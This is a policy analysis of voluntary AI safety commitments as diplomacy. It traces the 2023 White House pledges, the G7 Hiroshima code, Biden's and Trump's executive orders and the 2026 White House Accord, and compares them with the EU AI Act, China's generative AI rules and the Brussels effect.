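# Voluntary AI commitments as international positioning: the United States, the UK, Japan and South Korea between the EU AI Act and China

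## The pledges, the EU AI Act and the contest with China

Voluntary AI commitments are public safety promises that AI companies make at a government's request, with no legal obligation to keep them. Seven US companies gave the best-known set to the White House on 21 July 2023. Over the next ten months, Japan led the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, to a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The UK held the first international summit on AI safety, then co-hosted a second with South Korea, at which 16 companies made further pledges. During the same period, the European Union finished a binding law, the EU AI Act. China, which already had binding rules for AI services at home, proposed its own plan for governing AI worldwide.

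One can judge the pledges as safety policy, by what the companies promised and whether they delivered, and also as diplomacy. In 2023 many governments had no AI law and were watching to see whose approach to follow. A set of pledges from the leading companies was something to show them.

### Pledges, soft law and binding rules

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that works through reputation. The government that asked for it can praise or embarrass the company but cannot fine it for falling short. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, found no enforcement terms in the US announcement, but said the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, may treat a broken public promise as an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC probably could not act against a company that openly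 withdrew its promise, because the company would not be misleading the public.

Soft law is the broader term for written rules that are meant to guide conduct but that no court will enforce. Governments or international bodies usually draft it. Lawyers often count company pledges as soft law, and the line between the two is blurry, but it matters who makes the promise. In the G7's Hiroshima code, governments wrote down what developers ought to do, and any developer may follow or ignore it. The White House pledges name the companies that made them, so critics know which companies to hold to them.

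A statute such as the EU AI Act binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree to it, and a regulator or court can penalise those who break it. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and usually applies to companies only once a state has written its terms into national law. Neither the Hiroshima code nor the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk that governments signed at the UK summit, is a treaty.

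A technical standard is a detailed specification, for instance of how to test or document a system, from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization. Firms are usually free to ignore one, but lawmakers can attach consequences to it. For example, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a model provider that follows a European harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity" under the EU AI Act, so regulators start by assuming it complies.

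### The timeline, April 2021 to August 2026

| Date | Event | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the EU AI Act | Draft statute |
| May 2023 | G7 leaders, meeting in Hiroshima, launch a joint process on AI | None yet |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its version of the Act, with rules for generative AI | Draft statute |
| 10 July 2023 | Seven Chinese agencies issue rules for generative AI services, effective 15 August | Binding |
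| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments | Voluntary |
| 12 September 2023 | Eight more companies join them | Voluntary |
| 18 October 2023 | China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative | Soft law |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | Binding, mainly on federal agencies |
| 30 October 2023 | The G7 agrees the Hiroshima code | Soft law |
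| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments, China's among them, sign the Bletchley Declaration at the UK summit | Soft law |
| 9 December 2023 | EU negotiators reach a provisional deal on the Act | Draft statute |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | Voluntary |
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | Binding, in stages |
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's bans on certain AI practices start to apply | Binding |
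| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply | Binding, without fines for a year |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission begins enforcing those duties | Binding, with fines |

The EU started well before the others and finished well after them. Its 2021 proposal came 19 months before ChatGPT, and *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes how the chatbot's rapid spread caught European policymakers off guard and forced significant changes to the draft. In May 2023, two parliamentary committees backed separate regimes for general-purpose AI and foundation models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The full Parliament followed in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its version would have required systems like ChatGPT to disclose that AI had generated their output, according to a press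 text in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*.

The White House announced its pledges five weeks after that vote, while the EU's rules for general-purpose models were still under negotiation. Which government moved first depends on what one counts. The EU had the earliest proposal, but the United States obtained company promises before the EU had a final text. China had finished its binding rules for generative AI eleven days before the White House ceremony, and they took effect almost two years before the EU's duties for model providers.

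Four of the texts in the table appeared within about two weeks in October and November 2023, so it is hard to credit any one of them with shaping the others. The US executive order was the only one of the four with domestic legal force. Chun and colleagues count more than 100 tasks in it, spread across more than 50 federal entities. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The EU has delayed part of the AI Act. Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and rules for high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices on 2 August 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect six days before the first of these dates. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products, according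 to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) statement. The amendment did not delay the duties on model providers, which are the part of the Act that overlaps most with the companies' pledges.

### What the White House companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) sets out eight promises made by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have testers attack their models to find flaws, a practice called red-teaming, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and bias. They would work toward sharing information on risks with one another and with governments. They would guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who holds them to run it, and would reward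 outsiders for reporting flaws. They would mark AI-generated audio and images with watermarks or other data on origin, and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. They also promised to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where a promise mentioned particular models, it covered only generative models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. The promises on testing and reporting therefore did not apply to the products people were using in July 2023. The promise to limit access to model weights to staff whose jobs required it was specific enough for an auditor to check, but the companies committed only "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams. No promise had a deadline, a numerical threshold or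 an outside body to verify it. Three days after the ceremony, the US privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that it saw no method for holding the companies to account, and called for enforceable rules from Congress and regulators.

The July text describes the pledges as a first step toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. When Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges a "bridge to government action". Cohere is Canadian and Stability is British, and several of the eight were better known for chips, data or business software than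 for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day). Perhaps for that reason, the second version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), adds a sentence recognising that a company's responsibilities depend on its role in developing AI.

### What the EU AI Act demands of model providers

Most of the Act sorts AI systems by use, from banned practices and high-risk uses to the large majority, which it does not regulate. General-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have separate rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation to show the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, and give businesses that build on the model the information they need. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content.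 Those outside the EU must appoint a representative there, because the duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers of openly licensed models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary.

The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. It presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and can then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. Unless the Commission agrees, the provider must evaluate the model, including by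 adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and secure the model and the hardware it runs on.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks these rules, intentionally or through negligence, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million; a company with turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives it misleading information or refuses it access to a model for evaluation. The AI Office gained its powers over model providers on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027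 to comply.

The Act also lets providers sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. A provider that declines to sign must still meet the same duties and show by other means that it does, whereas companies that declined the White House pledges faced no such requirement.

The White House list and the EU duties overlap considerably. Both cover adversarial testing, protection of model weights and the marking of AI-generated content, though the EU handles marking through separate transparency rules for AI systems. The White House list has no counterpart to the EU duties on copyright and the summary of training content, and the EU duties include nothing like the promise to use AI to address society's great challenges. The larger difference is that the American companies promised to publish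 reports of their own design, whereas an EU regulator can demand documents and test the model itself.

### China's binding rules in 2023

China regulated AI one use at a time. Chun and colleagues date its rules on recommendation algorithms to March 2022 and its first rules on AI-generated media to January 2023. The Chinese government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) came next. Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) describes them as the country's first binding regulation on generative AI. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempt research and internal use. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content such as incitement to subversion or separatism. They must also use lawfully sourced training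 data, obtain consent for personal information, act to prevent discrimination and label generated images and video. A service capable of influencing public opinion or mobilising people must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Penalties come mostly from existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws have no provision, regulators can issue warnings and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

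These rules overlap with the American pledges on labelling and discrimination but hardly at all on catastrophic risk. The measures do not address biological weapons or self-copying models, and they set no threshold of computing power. Their controls on what a chatbot may tell the public go much further than anything the White House asked for. Article 6 also encourages participation in writing international rules for generative AI, so China had put that ambition into a domestic regulation three months before it announced its global initiative.

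### Positioning, and the question of motive

Positioning means using a policy to gain influence over other states or standing with them. One way to do this is to set a norm first. Whoever writes the first text that others take seriously chooses the terms and the list of risks, and later drafters often amend that text instead of starting again. The White House had something like this in mind when it said in July 2023 that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct.

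Governments can also position themselves by offering undecided countries an alternative to someone else's rules. EU law tends to spread beyond the EU because firms apply it everywhere or other states copy it, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. A government that dislikes this prospect can promote pledges as a different model, which other countries can adopt easily because pledges need neither a statute nor a new regulator.

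A government can also show leadership against a rival, in this case China. This depends on who convenes the meeting, who attends and whose document they sign, and it may succeed even if the document has little substance. A text can also spread to many countries without doing much for the reputation of the government that wrote it, so evidence for one form of positioning is weak evidence for another.

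None of this establishes why the governments acted. The July 2023 document has passages that support either account. Its testing promises cover weapons and cyberattacks, and it anticipates new laws and enforcement at home, but the paragraph that mentions those laws also discusses the international code. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), names 20 governments that the administration had already consulted. An administration that worried mainly about risk at home, and had no statute to use, might well have taken quick promises from the companies and then told its allies. One that mainly wanted to shape foreign rules could have produced the same documents. Telling the two apart requires evidence about what officials gave up when the aims conflicted, whether they timed announcements to events abroad, whether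 anyone later checked on the companies, and whether there would have been a deal without a foreign audience.

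## How the United States tried to turn company pledges into an international standard

A government that sets the norm for a new technology gains an advantage because others must argue for any change. A state usually needs a law to attempt this, but the United States had no AI law in 2023 and little prospect of one. When President Biden signed his executive order on AI that October, Fortune (2023) reported that Congress was still in the early stages of debate, while the EU was finishing a law after more than two years of work.

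Most of the leading AI developers were American and sold the same models in many countries, so a promise made in Washington about how to test a model could affect users whose own governments had done nothing. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios, who directs President Trump's Office of Science and Technology Policy, put the users of the leading American AI platforms at a billion, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. American pledges could spread through foreign demand for American models, much as EU rules spread because firms want European customers.

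Voluntary pledges were also quick to secure. According to the White House, Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and those four companies and three others had made their pledges by 21 July.

A government that relies on its companies' consent can offer other countries only what those companies will accept. Its offer is also less useful to countries without large developers of their own. Kenya or Chile could endorse a set of pledges, but had no frontier AI companies to make them and would have depended on Washington to ensure that American companies kept theirs.

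### The 20 governments consulted before July 2023

The White House announcement of 21 July 2023, reprinted by the news site HSToday, lists 20 governments that the administration had already consulted on the pledges. Seven were in Asia and the Pacific (Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea), five in Europe (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK), four in the Americas (Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico), two in Africa (Kenya and Nigeria) and two in the Middle East (Israel and the UAE).

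The list includes the other six G7 members. It also includes the three governments whose AI diplomacy the United States promised in the announcement to "support and complement": Japan, which chaired the G7; the UK, which was planning its summit; and India, which chaired the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. Four of the 20 are EU member states. The list does not include China or the EU institutions, which were negotiating the AI Act at the time.

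The list is decent evidence that US officials saw foreign governments as an audience for the pledges before announcing them, since contacting 20 governments takes some planning. It is much weaker evidence of foreign support. The White House did not claim that any of the 20 had endorsed the pledges, asked for changes or agreed to seek similar promises from its own companies, and "consulted" could mean anything from a negotiation to a courtesy call. The administration also published the list itself on the day of the announcement, when it had good reason to present a deal with seven companies as the start of a coalition.

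Over the following months, the White House changed how it described these consultations. In July it said it had consulted the governments "on the voluntary commitments". In September it said it had consulted the same 20 "in developing these commitments", which suggests that they had some influence on the text. The White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the fact sheet for the October order, adds the European Union to the list but describes consultations on broader "AI governance frameworks", so it does not show that Brussels had a say in the pledges. The CyberWire's *The US Executive Order and international cooperation on AI standards* noted that China and Russia were still absent.

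The EU's omission in July may not mean much either. The administration may have been counting only national governments, and US and EU officials had other places to talk, including the G7, whose meetings the EU attends.

### The promise to "internationalise" the pledges

A week later, Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, and secretary of commerce, Gina Raimondo, wrote in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would work "to expand and internationalise" the pledges through the Hiroshima Process, the G7's talks on AI under Japan's presidency. They thought the G7's work could inform a code of conduct for companies and governments, along with common regulatory principles for states. They argued that because the United States was home to many of the leading companies, it had "the ability and responsibility to lead" on AI governance.

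This article is the clearest evidence of deliberate norm-setting among the 2023 documents. The heads of the two departments that would do the work wrote it, and they named the text they wanted to spread and the forum they would use. They also described the result they wanted, and three months later the G7 agreed the Hiroshima code of conduct. Judging how much that code owes to the American pledges requires comparing the two texts.

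The article appeared after the companies had made their pledges, so it shows what the administration wanted to do with the pledges once it had them. It does not show that officials had asked for them with the G7 in mind.

The published text uses British spelling, which suggests that the newspaper had many readers outside the United States. Blinken and Raimondo were appealing to those readers when they wrote that no country or company could shape the future of AI alone and promised developing countries a voice. They might have emphasized other points if they had been writing for Congress.

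They said that Washington would "align our domestic approaches" in forums such as the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a standing body for talks, and did not present the pledges as a rival to European law. They did not name China, but they warned that AI could become a tool of authoritarians and wanted countries with democratic values to guide AI governance.

### The second round and its foreign companies

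Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability, which joined in September 2023, were the only foreign companies to sign in either round. The Canadian government, one of the 20 that the White House had consulted, soon published pledges of its own. Its voluntary code for generative AI followed a set of guardrails similar to the American one, according to The Logic's *Cohere, Ada, OpenText sign on to Ottawa’s voluntary code for generative AI*.

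Canada's code is close to what Blinken and Raimondo had described, in which an ally obtains similar promises from companies in its own market. However, the American and Canadian codes did not merge into one standard. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the US Senate in a written statement that his company was the only developer of large language models to have signed both. If he was right, the American developers that had made promises in Washington had not repeated them in Ottawa, and Canada's code did not cover the most capable models on its market. The similarity between the codes does not prove that Ottawa copied Washington, since both governments were responding to the same products and public worries within a few months of each other.

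Cohere had its own reasons to sign. In an interview for Axios' *Good regulation will make for better business* (2023), Gomez welcomed that governments were thinking about regulation early instead of years into the boom. He also argued that companies selling to businesses need different rules from those selling to consumers, and a company with that view has an interest in taking part in discussions when governments draft rules.

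The Biden administration did surprisingly little to publicize its foreign signers. When Apple joined in July 2024, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the previous 15 signers as "leading U.S. AI companies", although two of them, Cohere and Stability, were foreign. If the administration had wanted the list itself to become an international register, it would probably have advertised those two and sought more. No company from Japan, South Korea or the EU ever joined. The administration seems to have planned to persuade governments and leave each of them to deal with its own firms.

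### Section 11 of the executive order

On 30 October 2023, Biden made that plan an official instruction in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). In the section "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad", he directed the secretary of state to lead efforts toward a strong international framework for AI, partly by encouraging friendly governments to back pledges like those American companies had already made.

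The rest of Section 11 promotes American texts other than the pledges abroad. Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to plan its work on global technical standards, following the principles of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US guide for organisations that build or use AI. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development had a year to write a handbook applying the same framework to conditions in other countries. The Department of Homeland Security was to plan how to get operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure abroad to adopt guidelines that it had yet to write for American operators.

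An executive order is stronger evidence than a newspaper article, because it binds the departments it addresses. The order made promoting the pledges part of the State Department's job, whether or not Blinken mentioned it in public. But the clause on pledges sets no deadline and requires no report, whereas the provisions on standards, development and infrastructure all have dates. In July 2024 the White House announced that agencies had completed all the order's 270-day actions on schedule. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on the order's first anniversary, counts more than a hundred completed actions. Neither claim shows how many allies, if any, the State Department persuaded to back similar pledges, because that task had no deadline.

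Biden signed the order on the day the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima code, so he was probably using Section 11 to put in writing what US diplomats had been doing since the summer and to instruct them to continue.

At home, Biden was already going beyond voluntary promises. In the same order, he used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models notify the government of training runs and share their safety test results. A foreign official could have concluded that Washington was recommending to others something it no longer thought sufficient for itself. A more charitable reading is that Biden was recommending pledges first and rules later. The wording gives this some support, since the clause on pledges goes on to call for "common regulatory and other accountability principles for foreign nations".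 Allies would still have had to trust that the rules would follow, because Congress had passed none.

### From safety promises to exports

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). The companies had made their pledges before the order existed, so the revocation did not release them from those pledges, but it did end the State Department's instruction to seek similar ones abroad. A statute would have been harder to undo, which is the main drawback of trying to set a norm without one.

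The ambition to set standards for other countries returned six months later in a different form. Trump's Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), states that the United States must ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", both to strengthen relationships with allies and to secure "continued technological dominance". Biden's officials had talked of leadership and partnership, and would probably not have used the word "dominance" in a document meant for allies.

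The order set up an export programme. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre storage, cloud services, AI models, security measures and applications, and name the countries or regions where they want to sell them. The government supports the winning packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance. The secretary of state chairs the group that coordinates the finance. As chair, the secretary must also examine foreign rules that might put American products at a disadvantage, and help partner countries create "pro-innovation" regulatory conditions. Two years earlier, the State Department's task had been to encourage other governments to seek safety promises from companies.

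Trump's order uses the phrase "governance models" once, in its statement of purpose, and never defines it. Its operative provisions do not mention safety testing before release, public reporting or watermarks. The provision closest to the 2023 pledges requires each package to include measures to secure the models. Still, exports can spread norms without any agreed text. A ministry that buys American chips, cloud services and models will usually end up with the technical standards and contract terms that come with them, and switching later costs money.

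Kratsios made the case for this approach to foreign governments at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, adding that governance had to be local. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He offered to help them build "sovereign" AI on American technology through a scheme to bring their leading firms into the export packages, money from US development and export agencies, and technical volunteers under the Peace Corps. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the delegation included under secretaries from the State and Commerce departments. The heads of those two departments had promised in 2023 to internationalise the pledges.

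Kratsios also told his audience that the United States did not want to impose global standards, which seems to conflict with an order whose stated purpose is worldwide adoption of American standards. The two positions are consistent if one distinguishes standards that governments negotiate from standards that customers accept when they buy. Kratsios objected to the first kind, and said of the second that "setting the gold standard" meant "winning on the merits". In the same speech, he announced an industry-led initiative on standards for AI agents.

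His rejection did not extend to all soft law. The United States signed the summit's non-binding Delhi Declaration, as did China, the EU and the other G7 countries, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). It had declined to join the statement from the previous summit in Paris. Brookings suggests the signature may show that Washington will accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding international rules and new institutions. That seems fair, but the evidence is thin because India wrote the declaration, which is mostly about sharing the benefits of AI, and it committed the United States to very little.

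### Voluntary review before release, June 2026

Voluntary safety arrangements then returned in Washington, first for cybersecurity. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he had rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two nearly identical.

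The order gave officials 60 days to design a review process with AI developers. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence and the defence of classified networks, decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and helps the government choose them. These partners get early access so that they can strengthen their defences, for example in critical infrastructure. No company has to take part, and this section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

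The 2023 pledges left testing to the companies and experts they chose. Under the new framework, the government itself can examine a model before outsiders use it, which gives officials more information than a promise to publish a report.

The arrangement in Trump's order would be hard for other countries to copy as a norm. The tests that decide which models qualify are classified, and the order provides for sharing the results with developers and researchers but does not mention allies. Its stated aims are an "America First cybersecurity effort" and "global AI dominance". The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes leadership as staying ahead in AI innovation. In Biden's order, leadership expressly included developing safeguards and promoting them to the rest of the world.

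### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signers as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times. Amazon and Microsoft had been among the first seven companies to make pledges to Biden.

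The Accord describes four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
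3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The Accord is more organised than the 2023 list, which described activities such as red-teaming and publishing reports. It describes a chain of people who are supposed to check on one another, but it drops most of the 2023 promises that concerned the public directly, including those on watermarks, bias and privacy.

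The Accord creates no legal duty and no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signers agreed that it "may make sense" at some point to turn the measures into law, which is weaker than the 2023 description of pledges as a bridge to government action. The Accord also has no common auditor or agreed testing method, as Business Standard points out, so two companies could pass their audits by meeting quite different standards.

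The first version had no dates. The companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Outsiders can at least check the first two easily. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

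### The Accord's foreign aim, if it has one

The 2023 pledges and the Accord are similar instruments, so it is easier to see how differently the two administrations treated other countries.

| | White House commitments | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| First signed | July 2023 | September 2026 |
| Companies | 7, rising to 16 | 6 |
| Foreign companies | Cohere and Stability | None |
| Outside check | Some testing by independent experts | External auditor or evaluator for each company |
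| Deadlines | None | Set in December 2026 |
| Foreign governments consulted | 20 named | None announced |
| Plan to spread it abroad | G7 code, then Section 11 | None announced |

The Accord's published terms refer to the rest of the world only in the opening, which mentions "a positive future for the American people and the world", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They do not mention allies, an international code or companies from other countries. The 2023 pledge document was also short, but it included a plan to work with allies on a code of conduct.

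At the signing, Trump spoke about foreign countries mostly as competitors. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place. Business Standard likewise interprets the Accord as an attempt to strengthen safeguards without slowing the companies down while the United States tries to keep its lead over China. On this reading, the Accord's foreign purpose is to answer calls for a pause in AI development, since a pause might let China catch up. Unlike the 2023 aim, this requires no other government to adopt anything.

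The administration could organise an international declaration when it wanted one. Five days after the Accord, the White House announced the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which Kratsios had led and 16 other countries endorsed, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Nine of the 16, including Japan, the UK, South Korea, Germany and Italy, were among the 20 governments that Biden's officials had consulted in 2023. India, whose role the Biden White House had singled out that year, was not among the 16. The declaration covers research funding, scientists' access to computing power, and the training of young researchers. It contains nothing like the Accord's audits or controls, although the signing ceremony had taken place the same week and many of the relevant governments were there.

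The Accord could still influence other countries without Washington's help. The companies sell to most of the world and have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they settle on a common form of audit, foreign regulators may find it convenient to accept the results. The companies would then have made the Accord an international norm themselves, as they might have done with the 2023 pledges without Blinken and Raimondo. It is too early to tell whether this will happen, since the first audits have not begun. An instruction to the State Department to seek similar agreements abroad, like the one Biden gave in Section 11, would be a clearer sign of intent, but Trump has not announced one.

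## Voluntary pledges as an alternative to the EU AI Act

While Biden's officials promoted company pledges abroad, the EU was trying to persuade other governments to adopt its AI law. Some evidence suggests that Washington offered undecided countries a lighter model so that they would not copy the EU's. Other evidence fits this interpretation badly, especially the EU's own proposal, in May 2023, to write a voluntary code together with the United States.

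### How EU rules spread

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012), the article that gave the effect its name, argued that the EU can export its standards without treaties or other states' cooperation. The effect is de facto when companies adjust to EU rules to keep their European customers and then follow the same rules elsewhere because one standard is cheaper than several. It is de jure when other governments write similar rules into their own law, sometimes because local companies that already comply with the EU rules lobby for them.

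A government has to meet five conditions to regulate world markets in this way, according to Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*:

1. Its market is so large that few global companies can afford to leave it.
2. It has the institutions and expertise to write rules and enforce them.
3. Its politicians are willing to make the rules strict.
4. The rules apply to something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can go to another country.
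5. Companies cannot easily run separate versions of their business for different markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility.

Bradford gives non-divisibility the most weight because it explains why companies apply some EU rules worldwide and others only in Europe. The obstacle to following different rules in different markets may be legal, since two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. It may also be technical or financial. Some companies could offer weaker protection outside Europe but decide that it would look bad.

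American pledges did not change the size of the EU market, the EU's capacity to enforce its rules or the location of European consumers. A company could still threaten to leave. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Risks Divide Biden Administration Over EU's AI Rules* (2023) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that his company might pull its products from Europe if the rules were too hard to follow. He later said that OpenAI would work to comply, as Bradford's theory would predict.

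The strictness of the EU AI Act is easier to influence. If the leading companies appear to behave well under voluntary pledges, European politicians who worry about competitiveness have a better argument for softening it.

Pledges could either strengthen or weaken non-divisibility. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer is unlikely to train a second one for Europe, so if the EU requires tests, users everywhere get the tested model. Anyone in the world can also read a summary of training data that a company publishes to satisfy the EU. Whole features and labels on AI-generated images are easier to vary by region. Some US companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services, according to the Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* Pledges give such companies a respectable lower standard to follow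 in the rest of the world. But they also commit the companies to testing that the EU requires anyway, which makes it cheaper to follow the European rules everywhere.

Voluntary pledges compete most directly with the EU AI Act as a model for other governments. Bradford thinks that countries with small administrations like EU law because it is precise and available in many languages, which in effect lets them outsource the drafting. A government can endorse a set of pledges quickly, but this gives it no power over a company that breaks them.

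### The case for calling the pledges a rival

Anyone who describes the pledges as a rival to the EU's law is making four claims:

1. The EU wanted other countries to copy its law.
2. Those countries had not yet decided what to do.
3. The pledges gave them an option that they would otherwise have lacked.
4. American officials meant the pledges to have this effect.

The EU wanted other countries to adopt AI rules like its own. Potkin, Nussey and Mukherjee (2023) reported in *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asia* that the EU and its member states had sent officials to discuss AI rules with at least ten Asian countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines. European governments were also talking to Canada, Turkey and Israel. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, told the reporters that she wanted the EU's rules "copied, applicable and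 mirrored", as had happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

By October the European Commission had more modest aims. A spokesperson said in Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) that it wanted similar principles and was not seeking full harmonisation. After several months of cool responses, officials may have lowered their aims to what they thought they could get.

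The Asian governments were undecided or leaning away from the EU's approach. An official in Singapore preferred to see how the technology developed before changing local rules, and officials there and in the Philippines worried that hasty regulation would stifle innovation. Japan leaned toward softer rules to support economic growth. After a meeting with Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, a South Korean official said that Seoul would keep talking to the EU but was more interested in what the G7 was doing.

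Potkin and colleagues published their report on 17 July 2023, four days before the White House ceremony, so the pledges cannot have caused these governments' reluctance. Southeast Asian countries had also begun drafting voluntary guidelines by June. At most, the pledges gave them another reason to do what they already preferred.

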